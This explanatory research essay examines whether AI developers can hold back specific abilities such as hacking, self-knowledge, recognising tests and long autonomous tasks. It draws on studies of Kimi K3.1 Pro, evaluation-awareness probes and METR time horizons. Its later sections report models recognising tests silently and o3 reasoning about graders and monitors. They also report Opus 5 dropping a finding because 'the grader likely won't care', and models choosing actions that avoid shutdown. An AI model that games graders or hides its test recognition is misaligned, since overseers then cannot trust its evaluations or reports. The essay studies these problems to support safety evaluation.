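Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have lost little ability elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI reports a score of 65.7%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. According to Maier, it scored 64.4% on a test of financial analysis, the highest of any model. On BenchCAD, which tests reconstructing three-dimensional objects as design code, it scored 92.7%, a few points behind the two American models. Its rate of false statements on a deliberately difficult internal test fell from 23.4% to 8.3%.

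All of these figures compare the released model with Kimi K3 or with other companies' models. Measuring how much the filtering hurt other abilities would require the unfiltered twin's scores on coding and office work. A loss of two or three points in coding would not show in a comparison with Kimi K3, because the extra reinforcement learning raised every score by more than that. Moonshot ran most of the tests itself, with its model at maximum effort, and Maier points out that it took some competitors' scores from public rankings and other companies' reports. The close scores with Opus 5.5 are therefore weaker evidence than a neutral tester's results would be.

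Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November, which would let outside testers measure the released version's hacking ability. The government and Irregular tests described above were of Kimi K3, so they provide a baseline but don't measure the filter's effect. Measuring that effect would also require the version with security data, which Moonshot is not releasing.

### Relative limits on open models

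According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot aims to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It did not promise a model that is bad at hacking. The company said that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and argued that open models help organisations check old software that seldom gets a security review. On the company's own test, the removal moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from slightly above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to slightly below it. Because Moonshot aims only to stay behind other models, a short delay is more useful to it than to a company that wants to keep an ability out of circulation.

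The same aim makes the limit depend on what other developers do. If closed models improve quickly, a developer that stays three months behind them will release a model with strong hacking skills every few months, and 81% on real flaws is already high for a model with open weights. The company can't withdraw the weights once they are released. An attacker with enough computing power could also train the released model on security tasks, which are easy to collect because the flaws and fixes are public. The result would perform roughly as well as Moonshot's own unfiltered version. This training would cost a fraction of the original post-training, but still more than most criminals could afford, because the model has nearly three trillion parameters.

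## Whether self-knowledge, test recognition and long tasks can be separated

A cautious developer might want to hold back other abilities besides hacking. Tests of alignment become unreliable once a model understands its own situation and can recognise a test. A model that can work alone for days could do AI research, or pursue a plan of its own, with little supervision. The third premise of the argument against selective delay is that abilities like these draw on the same general ability as a model's other abilities. If so, their scores should rise with the general component, and attempts to change them separately should fail.

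### Correlating other tests with a capability score

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check the first of these predictions. They worried that developers could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, and wanted to know which safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, common sense and knowledge, standardised them, and computed the first principal component, which explained 70.8% of the variance (78.3% for a separate set of 27 base models). A model's position on this component was its capability score, which was 4.58 for Llama-3 70B and −1.86 for Llama-2 7B. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability score.

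For comparison, the average correlation among the 12 ordinary benchmarks was 0.68, and the researchers counted anything below 0.40 as low. The table shows some of their results for chat models. They reversed the WMDP scores because knowing more about weapons is less safe, but the table shows them unreversed.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with the capability score |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
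| Knowledge related to biological weapons (WMDP) | 0.88 |
| Knowledge related to hacking (WMDP) | 0.86 |
| Everyday moral judgement (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Treating groups of people equally (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get past safeguards | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinions (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |

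Scores on tests of knowledge, including moral knowledge, tended to rise with general ability, while scores on tests of a model's tendencies often did not. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring it, because their results often contradicted plausible arguments about which benchmarks would be independent of general ability.

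Knowledge related to biological weapons correlated with the capability score more strongly than ordinary benchmarks usually correlate with one another. O'Brien and colleagues still kept it out of their models by filtering the training text, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities, although the third premise implies that it should be among the hardest things to hold back. The correlation probably arises because a model that reads and remembers more text learns more about every subject, so its knowledge of any one subject rises with the general component unless that subject's text is removed.

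The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and its benchmarks did not cover self-knowledge, test recognition or long tasks.

### Self-knowledge

Self-knowledge is a model's knowledge of what it is, how it was made and what it can do. The Situational Awareness Dataset, published by Rudolf Laine and colleagues in 2024, is a widely used test of it. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), the dataset has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories of task, and it tests both how models answer and whether they follow instructions. In one part, a model must tell which of 400 prompts come from evaluations and which come from ordinary use, with half from each. One prompt reads "Could you write me a lecture about Critical Path Method (CPM)?" It doesn't mention a tester, so the model can judge only by the style of the request.

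Scores on this and similar tests rose steadily in the early years, and *AI Awareness* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus scored far above chance. Laine and colleagues also found that the dataset's scores correlated moderately with MMLU. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats this as a reason to doubt that the dataset measures situational awareness specifically. That seems too strict, since almost any two tests of language models correlate. We would expect a moderate correlation if self-knowledge rises with general ability but also depends partly on something else.

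The same review raises the more serious doubt that a model may recognise a public benchmark only because it remembers the questions, and may describe itself correctly only because it is repeating phrases from its training. If so, some apparent self-knowledge is recall of particular texts, which a developer could in principle remove.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran an experiment that comes close to this. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text about AI. Their blocklist flagged general discussion of AI and passages about evil machines and other menacing non-human minds, but left basic knowledge about AI in place. It removed 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the mid-training text. They repeated some of the remaining text so that each model still trained on 550 billion tokens.

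The researchers then described situations to each model and had it choose between a safe action and one that would help it gain power, avoid shutdown or reach some other goal of its own. The unfiltered model chose the second kind 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a separate set of questions drawn from textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%. After both models went through the same post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 0.49 on seven ordinary benchmarks and the filtered model 0.48. The largest drop, from 0.33 to 0.28, was on a test of how well models handle the letters inside words. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the team could not repeat the runs to measure how much scores vary by chance.

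Filtering out a tenth of the text therefore did little harm to the models' other abilities. But the experiment measured how the models expected an AI to behave, not how much they knew about themselves. A filtered model might choose the safe action because it has read fewer stories about treacherous machines, while still knowing that it is a language model. Tice and colleagues also found that adding invented documents about AI systems acting well was a better way to change behaviour. It lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%, and scores on the ordinary benchmarks fell by two to four points. A developer who cares only about such choices has little reason to filter, so it may be some time before anyone tests whether filtering can remove self-knowledge.

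### Test recognition in open models

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher "this is a test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The rating can come from asking the model or from a probe that reads its activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the probe rates a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

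*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and reported that test recognition rises with size along a smooth curve. If that were right, test recognition would be clearly tied to the general component, which also rises with size. But the researchers left out the Qwen models, which did not fit the curve, because they suspected those models had seen benchmark questions in training.

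*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) includes Qwen again and tests more sizes within each family. Probe scores for Qwen 2.5 rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and rose again to 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2 they fell steadily, from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. Gemma's accuracy also fell when the models were asked directly, from 77% for the smallest to 51% for the largest. Two checks for memorised test prompts found nothing to explain the odd results.

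A larger study explains part of the disagreement. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to sort 500 conversations into tests and real use. The best model scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people. A tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07, which implies a gain of about 0.13 from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion). Within a model family, instruction tuning alone added 0.05 to 0.17. Longer reasoning before answering made no reliable difference.

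Much of this recognition also relied on what benchmarks look like. When the researchers used prompts whose format (benchmark-like or casual) no longer revealed their purpose, an instruction-tuned Gemma model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing. Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models and found only one significant correlation among the 15 pairs. They conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three loosely related things.

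Their conclusion may be too strong, because most of these models scored between 0.5 and 0.7 on the main test. When models differ so little, noise can hide a real correlation, just as a narrow range of models shrinks the general component. The results do show that test recognition follows general ability only weakly among open models of up to 32 billion parameters.

### Test recognition in the strongest models

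Among the strongest models the connection looks closer. The UK AI Security Institute showed Claude models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one an imitation, and asked them to tell which was which. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was right 72% of the time, Opus 4.8 86%, and Opus 5, released in July, 95%. General ability doesn't fully explain these results, since Mythos 5 was right only 88% of the time although it scored about the same as Opus 5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index (161.3 against 162.1).

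Opus 5 recognised tests best when asked, but in Anthropic's own audit it mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 did. Anthropic writes that the reason is unclear. In the institute's tests, Opus 5 raised the possibility 9.8% of the time in one setting and 2.8% in another. The institute attributes these low figures mainly to new methods that make its test environments more realistic.

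Other results also show a gap between what a model recognises and what it writes down. Heidari and colleagues found that all six open models they studied distinguished tests from real use internally, with a probe score above 0.7 at the best layer, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of this. Across prompts, the correlation between the internal signal and the written remarks stayed below 0.19. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced most of the observed suspicion, while the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2, a stronger model, contained none.

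Anthropic found a more worrying gap when it used a tool that translates Opus 5's activations into short descriptions. The task was to audit expenses, and the prompt did not mention grading. Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning that it would note an overlap between two charges. At the same point, the tool produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care", and Opus 5 left the note out of its final answer. The tool's descriptions are a model's guesses, but this one matched what Opus 5 did.

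If a model writes less often about being tested, that is therefore poor evidence that an ability has been held back, and developers can even cause such a drop on purpose. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) fine-tunes a model that puts a marker in its answers during evaluations, using transcripts from which an editor has removed any reasoning about being tested.

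OpenAI reported in March 2026 how such reasoning developed during part of the reinforcement learning for its model o3. This part trained the model only for capability and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model reasoned that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not simply become suspicious of everything. Metagaming, OpenAI's term for the wider habit of reasoning about graders, rewards or monitors outside the scenario, increased on both kinds of test. In one test it increased while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase.

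The third premise predicts this pattern. Working out what a hidden grader rewards can help on almost any reinforcement learning task, so models learn it from ordinary training, and developers have no separate set of exercises to leave out. OpenAI saw similar growth in later training runs.

### Attempts to change test recognition alone

After alignment training, OpenAI found that metagaming barely changed in one test (62.1% to 58.3%), rose in a second (23.5% to 54.5%) and fell in a third (54.9% to 2.7%), where the rate of bad actions also fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model in the third test stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it, so the drop may not show that training removed metagaming. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore advises readers to weigh good alignment results against the company's findings on evaluation awareness.

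A more direct method is steering, in which researchers add a multiple of the probe's direction to a model's activations while it runs. Nayan and colleagues cite an experiment on the reasoning model QwQ-32B, in which steering one way raised the share of answers that expressed awareness of being tested from 17.8% to 58.0%, and steering the other way cut it to 0.8%. In their own experiment, they steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers at once, which lowered its recognition score by up to 0.123. Steering with random directions of the same size had no such effect.

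The steering affected more than test recognition, however. It changed how often Llama complied with harmful requests by up to 7.5 percentage points, and Llama complied more when researchers steered it towards treating prompts as tests. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering could make Qwen3-32B return empty answers. Steering also works only while someone applies it and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is closer to hiding an ability, the H in the unlearning equation, than to removing it.

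Preventing a model from learning to recognize tests would be hard. Heidari and colleagues compared successive training stages of two Olmo models and found, using a probe, that the base models already distinguished tests from real use after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning strengthened this signal, and later stages left it about the same. A developer who changed only post-training would therefore start with a model that already had some of the ability. However, the probe might partly respond to the format of the prompts, an objection that Nayan and colleagues raise.

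Interventions on test recognition are much rarer than those on medicine or biology, and the ones above mostly changed what models said. The UK institute instead makes tests more realistic, which avoids having to change the model. But the tests have to keep improving, because models' error rate can fall from 28% to 5% in about three months.

### Long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete alone. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says the tasks come from machine learning research, software engineering and small jobs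 that involve operating software. The horizon therefore mostly measures performance on long technical work, and might be different for, say, running a business.

Time horizons follow the general component closely. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the horizon. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* compared the values of Anthropic's version of the index, read off a chart, with the logarithm of the 50% horizon and found an R² above 0.99. The fitted line predicted a horizon for Opus 4.7 of 18.8 hours at 50% success and 2.6 hours at 80%.

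Part of this agreement comes from the range of models included, as it does for the general component. Suppose an index predicts every model's horizon with a typical error of one doubling. If the predicted horizons in a group have a standard deviation of four doublings, R² is 16/(16 + 1), or 94%. If the group contains only recent models and the standard deviation is one doubling, R² is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, although the predictions are equally accurate. METR's long span of release dates raises the correlations in this way. Epoch AI notes that current models do differ on the test. Its index also uses time horizons as an input, so some of its agreement with them is built in.

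An R² above 0.99 is still a very close fit, because it means the typical error is less than a tenth of the spread among the models. But the index itself is uncertain. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it calculated the scores from 11 evaluations instead of 25. This changed every model's score, so *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* had to fit the line again. Anthropic's 95% range for Opus 5 runs from 158.0 to 167.3. If five points still correspond to a doubling on this scale, the predicted horizons at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 3.6. The index can therefore follow the general trend in long tasks without ruling out that a model is two or three times better at them than its score implies.

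As with a long exploit, better reliability at each step would lengthen horizons without special training. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of finishing a task of t hours is e^(−λt). Its 50% horizon is 0.69/λ, so halving the rate of fatal mistakes doubles the horizon.

The predictions for Opus 4.7 suggest that this is only part of the explanation. If the model made mistakes at a constant rate λ, its 80% horizon would be 0.22/λ, about a third of its 50% horizon, but the predicted ratio is about a seventh. The model would therefore fail on more of the short tasks, and succeed on more of the very long ones, than a constant rate implies. A model probably lacks the knowledge or skill for some tasks, however short they are, which is another reason why horizons follow general ability.

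Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component suggests that developers can push ability on long tasks somewhat ahead of other abilities. Holding it back seems harder, and commercial pressure favors improving it. A developer could leave long tasks out of reinforcement learning, but better reliability on short tasks would still lengthen the tasks a model could complete. Opus 5 likewise completed long attacks on simulated networks without any training aimed at them.

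### Subjects and skills

These results and the earlier experiments suggest a distinction between subjects and skills. A subject, such as medicine, is a body of knowledge that a model learns from text a developer can find. A skill, such as guessing what a grader wants, is something that many different tasks train at once. If a developer leaves out a subject's text, the model does not learn the subject, so the spillover share is near zero. Leaving out the exercises named after a skill has much less effect, because the other tasks still train it. Both kinds of ability rise with the general component by default, so correlations cannot be used to distinguish them.

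Programming is a skill, but models trained without code became much worse at it, because nearly all of the practice comes from one recognisable kind of text. A better criterion is how much of the training that teaches an ability a developer can identify and do without. A developer whose customers are not doctors can identify medical text and do without it. Programming text is also easy to identify, but few developers could do without it. The training that teaches metagaming is hard even to identify, because it is spread over every task that has a grader.

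Hacking combines knowledge of known flaws and attack tools with the skill of finding new flaws in unfamiliar code. The skill is the part that improved in Kimi K3.1 Pro without the security data.

Self-knowledge is the hardest case because a model can obtain it in two ways. The first is by learning facts from text, such as which company made it, how developers train models and what particular safety tests look like. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* summarises research in which models fine-tuned only on a description of a test, with no examples, were able to pass it. Filtering out such descriptions would therefore remove information the model could use. Tice and colleagues also suggest removing detailed discussions of methods for monitoring a model's reasoning, because these could help a model infer when someone is reading its reasoning.

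A model can also infer from context that it is being tested. A request can look too tidy, a file can contain an implausible company name, or a task can have an obvious right answer that happens to test honesty. To notice this, a model needs to know what ordinary requests look like, and it learns that from ordinary text. Developers also tell a model many facts about itself, for example with an instruction that begins "You are an AI assistant". O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can use biology information in the prompt, so a filtered model could also use what it is told about itself.

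Partial removal could still help. The danger described in the first section requires a model to recognize that it is being tested and to know how the test works. Filtering might not prevent recognition, but it could make it harder for a while to know how the test works, because a model that has never read about an evaluation would have to guess what its designers count as a pass. This advantage would probably shrink as models get better at guessing. OpenAI's account of o3 shows a model making such guesses constantly, sometimes wrongly.

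A fairly cheap experiment could test the distinction. Researchers could train two copies of a small model, removing discussion of AI evaluations from the training text of one. They could then give both copies the Situational Awareness Dataset and a set of prompts whose format does not reveal whether they are tests. If the distinction is right, the filtered copy would do much worse on questions about how developers train and test models, but nearly as well as the other copy at telling a test from a real request.
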